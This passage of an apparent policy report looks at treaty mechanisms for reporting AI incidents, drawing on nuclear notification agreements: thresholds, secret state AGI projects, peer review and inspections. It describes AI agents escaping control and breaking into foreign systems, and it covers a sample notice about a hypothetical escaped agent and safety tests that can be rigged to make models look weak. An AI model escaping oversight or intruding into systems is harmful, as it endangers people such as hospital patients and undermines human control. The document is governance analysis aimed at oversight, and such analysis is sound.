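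The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents began 22 days apart and involved the same developer. If they also shared a technical cause, assessors would have to judge them together under the 30-day window that Gomez and colleagues allow. But OpenAI did not record the first incident until about a month after the second, and assessors cannot link incidents until both have been discovered.

### How many warnings are too many?

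A low threshold would have caught both cases, but it could also swamp the officials who read the notices. Suppose a treaty required notice whenever an agent entered any foreign system without permission. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. At a hypothetical rate of one violation per million runs, every billion runs would produce a thousand notices from one company. Even the single email about Medicare sat unread for a day and a half. Each notice would also describe a weakness in somebody's computers, which is a reason not to circulate thousands of them.

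A high threshold would make every warning worth reading. If the trigger were California's definition of a catastrophic risk (50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), governments might go years without sending one. That threshold would also have missed both of the 2026 cases, and the first notice would arrive after people in another country had died. With so few warnings, the officials who had to send the first serious one might never have sent one before.

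An unnecessary warning usually wastes a few hours, as Slovenia's did over Krško, while failing to warn can leave a weakness open for weeks. This favours a fairly low threshold for notification, as long as reporting does not bring punishment. Aviation collects many near-miss reports partly because its international rules make prevention the sole purpose of an investigation, rather than blame. AI companies that face fines and lawsuits have no such assurance.

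A treaty could also use two thresholds. Parties would have 24 hours to report anything on a short list, and could report lesser incidents and near misses together at regular intervals. The list might contain the three conditions from Gomez and colleagues' third question, plus any confirmed break-in by an AI agent into the systems of a foreign government or a foreign operator of critical infrastructure. The Medicare incident would qualify under the last item. The Hugging Face incident would qualify only if the parties agreed that a developer has lost control of its agents when it does not know they are attacking someone, so they would need to settle the wording on loss of control beforehand.

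Break-ins would probably be the hardest item for governments to accept. Their intelligence agencies enter foreign computers on purpose and increasingly have AI to help them. No government will promise to report these break-ins within a day.

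## Would a secret state AGI project be covered?

Even a well-drafted trigger has no effect on a project the treaty excludes, and governments have most reason to exclude their own secret work. As of the end of 2026, no government has publicly acknowledged a secret AGI project, though several programmes and proposals in the United States and China have some features of one.

### What governments run, and what others want them to run

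The closest American candidate for a secret state AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy is combining its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform and training AI models for research. The White House has likened the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret. Some of the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so many of their staff already work under strict secrecy rules.

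Companies provide much of the money and computing power for Genesis. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD committed more than $1 billion in total, and observers expected another $100 million from the federal budget, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). An opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), later put developers' pledges of computing power at $2.4 billion. Adam Tooze, a contributing editor of the Financial Times, finds the comparison with the Manhattan Project unhelpful because business leaders, rather than scientists, soldiers or officials, now play the main part in AI. Genesis is a government project, but its stated purpose is scientific discovery, so it is not a state AGI project.

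Trump has also said that he "might" take government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is the government's stake of about 9.9% in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. A stake like that would not let the government direct a company's research. Secrecy rules could matter more, because a government can classify work done under a defense contract without owning any of the company. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

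Two new American bodies have "Super Intelligence" in their names but do not build AI. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, will consult companies, infrastructure providers and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Justice Department's task force coordinates legal action against AI misuse, as The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

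Some proposals would create a true state AGI project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project with companies, at heavily secured sites. He thought this would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by one state or by large technology companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of private hands. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such calls, describing them as the usual reaction to a powerful new technology.

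The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute founded in 2020, fits the definition of a state AGI project better than Genesis does, but it publishes research and does not appear to lead the field. Its director, Zhu Songchun, urged the Chinese government in 2023 to give AGI the priority it once gave to nuclear bombs and the country's first satellite. China's strongest models come from companies such as Moonshot AI, and there is no public sign that the government has merged their work into one national project. But Chinese law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services and keep that assistance secret, so foreigners might not know if the government took over a company's research.

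### How a government could leave its project out

A treaty modeled on the Early Notification Convention would have to specify whether to treat an AGI project like a nuclear reactor or a nuclear weapon. The Convention covers reactors "wherever located", but Article 3 makes notification of weapon accidents voluntary. An AGI project partly resembles both, because a training facility can have an accident and the finished model may serve as a weapon. A government that wanted to avoid reporting would argue that its project is more like a weapon, so that notification would be voluntary.

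The Convention on Nuclear Safety would be even easier to avoid, because it covers only plants that a government calls civil. If an AI treaty copied this limit, a government could remove its project from the treaty by moving it to the defence ministry. If the project stayed under the treaty, a clause like Article 27 would still let the government withhold whatever its secrecy laws protect.

Existing AI law has similar gaps. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. A system that also has civilian users stays covered, but the Act separately exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. The French defence ministry could therefore train an AGI system and have a serious accident in testing without having to report it under the Act.

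The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. An AGI project for a country's army would almost certainly count as a defence matter and therefore be excluded.

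Trump announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that neither their content nor their timing was public. It is therefore unknown whether the guardrails would apply to either government's own projects.

### The argument for secrecy

Officials who wanted to keep incidents secret could make an argument in three steps:

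1. An incident report reveals what a project can do, where it is or how to attack it.
2. Rivals would exploit that information.
3. A government will therefore classify the incident or define it as outside the treaty.

Incident reports reveal something about a project, but how much depends on what they contain. An account of how an agent broke into a bank, for example, also describes what the agent can do. The developer's location is easier to protect, since an agent may attack from rented computers far away. But if the project's existence is secret, even the shortest report could reveal it.

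Rivals could also exploit some reports. If a government announced that someone had stolen its model, other intelligence services would start looking for a copy. If it described the security flaw the thief used, others could try it elsewhere. The United States and China are close enough in AI for a small advantage to matter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

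However, secrecy protects less than officials tend to assume. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that an AI project's key ideas would leak to rivals even under security as tight as at Los Alamos. News of accidents can leak too. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet weapons site. The CIA learned of the accident within a few years, but the Soviet Union did not publicly admit it until 1989. Soviet secrecy was better at hiding the accident from people living nearby than from the rival government.

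A government may disclose an incident even if the report would help rivals, because staying silent can also be harmful. If a military agent escapes and enters another country's power grid, the victim may mistake the accident for an attack. The government responsible then has a strong reason to explain quickly, even if doing so reveals that it has such an agent. Governments have also accepted heavy intrusions when they were frightened enough. Finke attributes states' acceptance of IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to their belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger.

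A government has much more reason to stay silent about an incident that nobody abroad would notice. Suppose researchers lose control of a model for two days inside a closed laboratory and then shut it down. The government would gain little by reporting this and would reveal a lot. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to obey an AI agreement that lacks strong enforcement, but a hidden accident does not harm a government's reputation. Other AGI projects might need to hear about this loss of control more than about a break-in, since they could be about to have the same accident.

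### What Washington and Moscow told each other

Rival governments have promised to share sensitive warnings before. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which grew out of talks on limiting their missiles. It covers accidents with nuclear weapons, which the Early Notification Convention left out fifteen years later. They added a narrower agreement on launch notices in 1988, and the Federation of American Scientists publishes its text. Together, the two agreements required these messages:

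| Agreement | What each side had to send | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 1971, Article 2 | Immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war | The weapon's design and the cause of the incident |
| 1971, Article 3 | Immediate notice if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of war | How the systems work and how far they can see |
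| 1971, Article 4 | Advance notice of missile launches beyond its territory in the other side's direction | The missile's design and payload |
| 1988 | The date, launch area and impact area of a long-range missile test, at least 24 hours ahead | The same |

Article 3 is the strongest evidence against the argument for secrecy. A government that reports interference with its warning radars tells its main enemy that it may be less able to detect an attack. Both governments accepted this duty because the alternative was worse, since either side might take an unexplained radar failure as the start of a missile attack.

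Unlike Article 5 of the Early Notification Convention, the 1971 agreement doesn't list what a notification must contain. It also gives neither side a right to inspect. One of its most useful provisions, which covers other unexplained nuclear incidents, is optional. Each side "may" inform the other or ask it for information, but the other side has no duty to answer.

It is hard to tell how often either government has used the accident clause. The closest case on the public record came in October 1986, a week after the Soviet Union signed the Early Notification Convention, when an explosion near Bermuda crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Gorbachev told Reagan about it the next day, and Tass announced it. The submarine had surfaced, so the Americans would soon have learned of the explosion anyway, but they also needed to know that it was an accident.

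In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow as a permanent channel for routine warnings. The American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the centres to help manage crises, but the final text (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, 1987) is more modest. At first, the required messages were notices of missile launches. Either side could send others as a sign of goodwill, but the 1971 agreement still directed urgent accident warnings to the hotline between the two leaders.

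The centres became busy as later treaties required more data. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. Staff test the line every two hours. When Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, the United States kept sending its notices voluntarily until June, and both sides kept the channel open for notices of missile launches.

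The centres have carried far fewer messages about unexpected events. According to figures in Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American centre handled almost 13,000 New START messages from 2017 to 2022 but only 26 about cybersecurity, including those exchanged with European countries. Governments readily reported planned missile movements that the other side's satellites might have seen, but said much less about computer intrusions, which are closer to what an AI treaty would cover.

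Still, the channel was useful when something unexpected happened. On 11 September 2001, American forces went on high alert after the terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The State Department used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. In 1995, Norway told Russia's foreign ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the crews watching the radars. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a message through Russia's risk reduction centre would probably have prevented the scare, although they accept that there is little public evidence of how much the centres reduce the risk of war.

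Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) still counts launch notices among the most important ways to reduce nuclear risk, even though prospects for new arms control are poor. The United States and China have less practice at this. The Straits Times reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Chinese government is not used to officials sending routine messages without constant supervision from above. But China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of missile launches, so the practice is not new to Beijing.

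### When technical detail requires trust

Experts disagree about whether an AI alert system must wait for better relations. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times that the substance would come only after the two governments had built trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the governments need only accept that they share vulnerabilities. Nuclear history partly supports both views, because how much trust governments need depends on what they exchange.

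Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States managed to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it failed. According to Hatz, Ding found that complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. One relevant technology is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working without the right code. A government can recommend such locks to a rival without revealing much. Helping the rival build a good one is riskier, because the rival's engineers may learn how the helper's own locks work and how to defeat them.

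Ding studied the sharing of technology, not accident warnings, so his findings apply to incident reports only by extension. They suggest that a government would need very little trust to tell a rival that an agent had escaped and which computers it had reached. It would need far more to explain how the agent got past its controls, because the same controls might still be in use on other models. A treaty could therefore require the warning at once and let the technical explanation come later, perhaps only to a small group of states that already cooperate. The drawback is that other developers would learn late, or never, how to prevent the same accident.

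### Writing the project into the treaty

The simplest remedy is to define the treaty's scope by activity. It could cover any AI system above the agreed threshold, "wherever located" and whatever its purpose, including systems that armed forces or intelligence services build. This would remove the incentive to move a project to the defence ministry. Governments would object that it exposed their espionage, so the treaty would probably have to exempt operations that a government had ordered. It would still cover incidents in which an agent went beyond its orders. A government could try to hide such an incident by falsely claiming that it had ordered whatever the agent did, but it would then be admitting to an attack.

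Clear wording would weaken the legal case of a government that claimed a military exception, and other governments could point to the text. But it would not force the government to comply, as Russia showed when it claimed such an exception after Nyonoksa.

Requiring only minimal information in a notice could ease states' fear of revealing too much. The 1988 agreement reduced a missile notice to a date and two areas, and an AI notice could likewise leave out the model's design, its purpose and the laboratory's location. But sending any notice may still reveal that a secret project exists. Drafters could reduce this problem by having each country send all its notices from one national office, without naming the system's owner. If the office regularly reported companies' incidents, a rival could not easily tell which notices concerned the government's own laboratory. This would not work in a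 country with few AI companies, or if the office sent only one notice in five years.

The project's managers should not decide whether to notify, because they would be reporting their own failure. An AI treaty could require each government to have an office outside the project with security-cleared staff, direct access to incident logs and the authority to send the minimum message without the project director's approval. This would go further than the separation of regulators that Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires. Under the 1987 agreement, the United States put its centre in the State Department, while the Soviet Union put its own in the Ministry of Defence.

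Telling a dozen more people about a secret project that employs thousands would add little risk, although officials would fairly object that any of them could betray it. A greater weakness is that the outside office would still answer to the same president or party leadership, who could order it to keep quiet.

An outside office also depends on people inside the project telling it the truth. Staff who reveal state secrets usually risk prison. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, described it to a British newspaper in 1986 and served eighteen years. A government is unlikely to protect an employee who warns a foreign country directly, but it might agree to protect one who reports an incident to the cleared office at home. American intelligence staff can already take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has fourteen days to judge its credibility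 before it goes to Congress. Fourteen days would be far too slow if an AI agent had escaped. Managers would worry about false alarms from staff who do not know the whole operation, but the office could check a report before sending anything abroad.

The treaty could let a state demand an answer when it suspects a foreign AI system of attacking it, as WHO can under the health regulations. A rival could abuse this right by sending dozens of questions to find out what a secret project can do. To limit abuse, the treaty could require the asking state to attach evidence, such as records of the intrusion, and allow only three answers: the system is ours, it is not ours, or we are still checking.

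A government could still lie, as someone probably did about the ruthenium in 2017. It could also say for months that it was still checking, unless the treaty set a deadline. The duty to answer would work best after an incident with effects abroad, because other states would otherwise have nothing to ask about. Disclosure of a loss of control that never left the laboratory would still depend on the outside office and the staff who reported to it.

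### A sample message

Suppose the defence ministry of State A is secretly developing an AGI system. At 02:10 one night, an agent in a test gets out through a maintenance connection, rents servers in State B and enters a hospital network there. Engineers notice at 05:10 and cut the connection half an hour later. They do not know whether the agent left working copies behind. The cleared office outside the project could send this notice to State B and the treaty's secretariat:

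| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Sender | National AI incident office, State A. Message 1, sent 3 March, 08:15 UTC |
| Event | An AI agent under our jurisdiction has entered computers in State B without authorisation |
| Intent | Nobody ordered this action. It is not directed at State B |
| Time | Began about 02:10 UTC. We cut the agent's connection at 05:40 UTC |
| Systems affected | Rented servers at one data centre and at least one hospital network. List of addresses attached |
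| Present danger | Copies of the agent may still be running on these systems |
| Advice | Disconnect the listed machines from outside networks, move patients' care to backup systems and preserve all records |
| Unknown | Whether the agent copied or changed patient data |
| Contact | Duty officer, available at all hours. Next message by 12:00 UTC |

The notice omits the owner, the laboratory's location, the model's size and abilities, the purpose of the test and how the agent escaped. State B would still learn that somebody in State A has an agent that can rent servers and enter a hospital's network. It could have learned most of this from its own records if it had noticed the intrusion. The notice adds where the agent came from and that nobody sent it deliberately. In this respect it is much like the American message to Moscow on 11 September.

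The hospital needs the list of addresses most in the message. Its technicians can act on the list without knowing how the agent works, and a delay of even a few hours could affect patients. The line about what remains unknown also matters, because without it State B might assume the data are safe.

State B cannot immediately confirm that the intrusion was an accident, because a hostile government could send the same notice to cover a deliberate attack. But State B can check some of the notice's claims, such as whether the agent's traffic from State A stopped at 05:40 and whether the list includes every machine the agent entered. If State B found the agent active on a hospital server missing from the list, it would have reason to doubt the rest of the notice, though an honest government might also have missed the server in the first hours of an emergency.

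## Could national reports and peer review work for AGI projects?

The hospital would learn from State A's notice which machines to disconnect, but the notice would not show whether the same laboratory was likely to lose control of another agent next month. Other governments would need regular reports like those under the Convention on Nuclear Safety to judge that. A government cannot report on an AGI project that it denies having, so regular reporting suits a project whose existence is public but whose details are secret.

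### A national report on a state AGI project

Suppose State A has now acknowledged its project and files a report for other parties to question. As in the nuclear reviews, they work from documents and do not visit the laboratory. The nuclear treaty's main headings carry over fairly easily:

| Heading | What State A would report | What other parties could check | What would rest on State A's word |
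|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Which rules bind the project, and who can stop a training run | Published laws and budgets | Whether secret orders exempt the project |
| Separate regulator | Who supervises the project, with what staff and money | The regulator's place in the government, and who can dismiss its head | Whether its staff see everything, and whether it has ever refused the project anything |
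| Safety assessment | Tests during and after training, security of the weights, and ways to shut the model down | Whether the methods make sense, and the results for any model that outsiders may run | Results for secret models, and any tests left out of the report |
| Incidents and lessons | Incidents and near misses since the last report, with causes and remedies | Incidents that reached foreign computers | Everything that stayed inside the laboratory |
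| Emergency plans | Who disconnects the system, whom they call and how often they practise | Whether the contact point answers, and how joint exercises went | Whether the shutdown works on the real system |

Documents reveal most about the law and the regulator. Readers of Japan's 2010 report could see that NISA was part of the economy ministry. Similarly, reviewers of State A could notice that its regulator had the legal power to halt a training run but only six employees. They could also ask for an example of the regulator telling the project to stop or change something. State A could invent one, but it would have to keep the story consistent through later reviews.

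Safety assessment is harder to review from abroad. Nuclear reviewers often know reactors of the same design in other countries, but AI reviewers may never have seen a model like State A's. They could still ask whether anyone had tested the model before engineers gave it access to the internet.

Other governments could compare the list of incidents with their own records. If State B had logged three break-ins by State A's agents and the report mentioned only one, State B could ask about the other two. State A could also give the treaty's secretariat a digital fingerprint of its full incident log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log. The code would reveal nothing about the incidents. If the log became public years later, reviewers could check that nobody had changed it, but not that it had been complete originally.

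### Thirty-one reports and no questions

The nearest existing equivalent of these reports comes mostly from companies. In 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for the code. Developers, providers and users of advanced AI can all file reports. They answer questions on seven themes, including risk evaluation, information security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

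Twenty-five organisations filed reports in 2025, which Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called modest for a G7 initiative. The OECD then simplified the form and received 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. More than 50 organisations had pledged to file. The list of pledges in OECD (2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but also a preparatory school. It also includes CEA, France's state atomic research organisation, so public bodies can take part too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list, though a company can file without a pledge.

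The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question, file at least once a year and attest that their answers are accurate. The secretariat checks that they have done so and that their links work, but it "will not assess or verify the substance". The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for filing inaccurate information or acting against its own report. This penalty is harsher than any in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but nobody is responsible for checking whether an organisation has done either of these things.

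The framework therefore lacks the questioning that distinguishes peer review from publication. Of the 31 organisations that filed in 2026, 26 build or use AI agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, only eight of these describe risk assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model itself. In a peer review, reviewers could ask the other 18 why they did not describe such assessments, and ask again at the next meeting if the answer was poor.

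### Joint tests with anonymous models

National AI safety institutes have technical staff who could ask such questions. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to a network of these institutes, founded in 2024. The network has published the results of three joint tests.

Nine members, not including the United States, took part in the third joint exercise, which tested AI agents. In one part, led by Singapore, the institutes used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. In the other, led by the United Kingdom, they measured the agents' hacking skills, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

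The institutes replaced the models' names with letters. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full account of the exercise, states that results and model capabilities were not the primary focus. This was sensible for a new field, but it meant that the joint tests did not put any company or government under review. Companies did not have to explain why their models did badly, and governments did not have to promise improvements.

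### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators see much newer systems. In 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Anthropic went further in September by promising to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

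Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a problem with these promises: evaluators can be inside a company and still learn little. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set out three conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish findings without undue influence, run and repeat the tests themselves, and continue the work over time. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for access may meet none of these conditions.

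California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the voluntary investigations of the attack on Hugging Face produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. California officials said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation either.

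Evaluators and auditors also differ from peer reviewers in that they normally report to the company or their own government, and other governments have no right to question their findings. In a state AGI project, a domestic evaluator would be judging the government that employed or licensed it.

Companies could instead review one another. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, proposes that AI companies evaluate one another's models before release, as American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through INPO, with the state enforcing the rules in the background. Elon Musk has also suggested peer review before release, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body like the one through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic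 and Google were working on a shared standards body in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

Bhardwaj acknowledges that companies could use such a body to keep out competitors or avoid stricter laws. A state AGI project poses a further problem, because a regulator backed INPO but no regulator has authority over a government.

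### Nine doublings between meetings

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need. If the trend continued, a government that reported every three years would let nine doublings pass between reports:

| Time between reports | Doublings | Growth in task length |
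|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9 | 512 times |
| 1 year | 3 | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |

If an AI agent could do an hour's work at the time of one report, its successor could do 512 hours' work, or about three months full-time, by the next. Each report would also be out of date before anyone discussed it. In the tenth nuclear cycle, seven and a half months passed between the deadline for reports and the meeting in Vienna. At the same rate of progress, the amount of work an agent could do would double nearly twice in that time.

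The trend may slow, but even at half the speed, the task length would grow more than twentyfold in three years. A system that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, but reviewers would still learn little about the systems at the end of that period from a safety assessment of one at the start.

The obvious remedy is to require reports more often, or whenever a new model appears. SB 53 requires large companies to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and, by default, to send California a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A government AGI project might never release a model, so a treaty would need to tie the report to an earlier event, such as the first time staff let a model act on its own.

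Frequent reports would strain the reviewers, though. A third of the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety asked no written questions in 2026, even with three years between reports. Governments could limit the workload by reviewing subjects that change slowly, such as the law and the regulator, only every three years. State A would update its safety assessment and incident list for each major model, and a small technical group could ask questions about those updates within weeks.

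### Too few peers, and most of them rivals

That technical group would be hard to staff. Adan and colleagues examined what each of the ten institutes did in the three joint tests and found that those leading a test also ran the models. In the third test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking results, but the study found no record of it running a model. Its staff may well have had the skill, but without the computers and access to the models, they could not have repeated the test to check the others' results.

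The governments with the most expertise are also the most likely to have AGI projects. China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. American reviewers would have reasons besides safety to want information about a Chinese project, so Chinese officials would be guarded in their answers. The two countries were in the same group at the 2026 nuclear review, but neither expected information about the other's reactor staffing to give it a military lead.

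A less advanced country can still be a useful reviewer. A Kenyan official could ask who in State A can stop a training run, or why nobody answered the emergency number during the last exercise, without knowing how to run a frontier model. The same is true of most questions about law, regulators and emergency plans. Countries without AGI projects would also have less to gain from stealing secrets, and they too would suffer if an agent escaped.

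For the technical questions, the parties could draw experts from institutes in countries that have experience of testing but no AGI project, such as Singapore. These experts would need their own computers and a secure budget. In the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the resources for running it were at most partly independent. Foreign experts would have much the same problem if State A supplied the machines and chose which model to load.

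### How to compare two safety tests

When nuclear regulators first reviewed one another's reports in 1999, they had decades of experience with reactors and could consult IAEA safety standards. AI evaluators are at a much earlier stage. The network of institutes completed its first joint guidance only in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers basics such as how to choose a benchmark, keep records and make two evaluations comparable.

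The joint tests show why these basics matter. In the third, one model's accuracy at hacking tasks fell as testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, while another model's hardly changed. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed. The institutes also used AI models to judge whether agents had behaved safely, but their verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in 23 to 28 per cent of cases on average and were usually more lenient.

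A government could make a dangerous model look weak without falsifying a result, by choosing unsuitable settings or leaving a fault in the test. State A's report should list its settings, the number of attempts and the tools it gave the model. Reviewers should also see some complete records of what the model did, since they could not tell from a score alone whether the model had failed or the test was faulty.

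Even a well-run test may not settle whether a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a warning from the UK's institute that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. It also discusses researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model unable to answer hard biology questions probably cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to help.

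Righetti proposes first identifying what evidence would persuade a government to act, then designing the test to provide that kind of evidence. For biological weapons, this might be a controlled trial of whether untrained people get further towards making one with the model's help. Rival governments could perhaps agree on two or three such tests long before they agreed on general standards. The tests would have to use a harmless substitute for the weapon, so governments could still argue about how much the results proved.

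Peer review is possible despite the lack of AI standards, since the Convention on Nuclear Safety contains no standards either. But nuclear reviewers who doubt a government's account can compare it with IAEA standards and with similar plants elsewhere. Reviewers of an AGI project would have little to support their doubts if State A insisted that its precautions were adequate.

### What inspectors would add

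Inspectors could check more of State A's claims for themselves. They could count the chips in a data centre, compare its electricity use with the training runs State A had declared, and read the original incident logs. They could also interview the regulator's staff without a manager in the room.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would begin by monitoring whether countries' own regulations met common safeguards and later try out audits and inspections of data centres. He also describes a check for national regulators that international inspectors could use. Inspectors would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. They would learn nothing about the content of the work.

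To persuade countries to accept the agency, Belfield would let only those with certified regulations import the most advanced chips. This could be a powerful incentive because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. But the restriction would put little pressure on the United States, which largely controls the supply, and it would weaken as China made better chips of its own. Belfield also accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train advanced models with less computing power or across many scattered sites.

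Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would give inspectors more power. It would apply to models above a set computing threshold, which the proposals they review put anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management, and an international network of safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Decisions to pause would depend on the same immature tests that peer reviewers would have to use. A government might accept an awkward question based on a doubtful test, but it would hardly stop its most important project because of one.

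A stronger body has some political support. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Zeng and colleagues. The Trump administration's objection to global governance would apply to either body, and even more strongly to foreign inspectors in an American laboratory.

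Inspectors would be better at finding an undeclared training run than at judging whether a declared model was safe. IAEA inspectors can measure nuclear material and know roughly how much a bomb needs. Inspectors of AGI projects could estimate from a chip count how large a model a state could train, but not what the model would do once connected to the internet.

Governments that refused inspections might still invite a foreign team to review their AGI regulator, as Switzerland did for its nuclear regulator in 2021. The team could spend two weeks reading the regulator's files on State A's project without entering the laboratory. But it might miss the regulator's lack of independence, as the team that reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator did in 2007.
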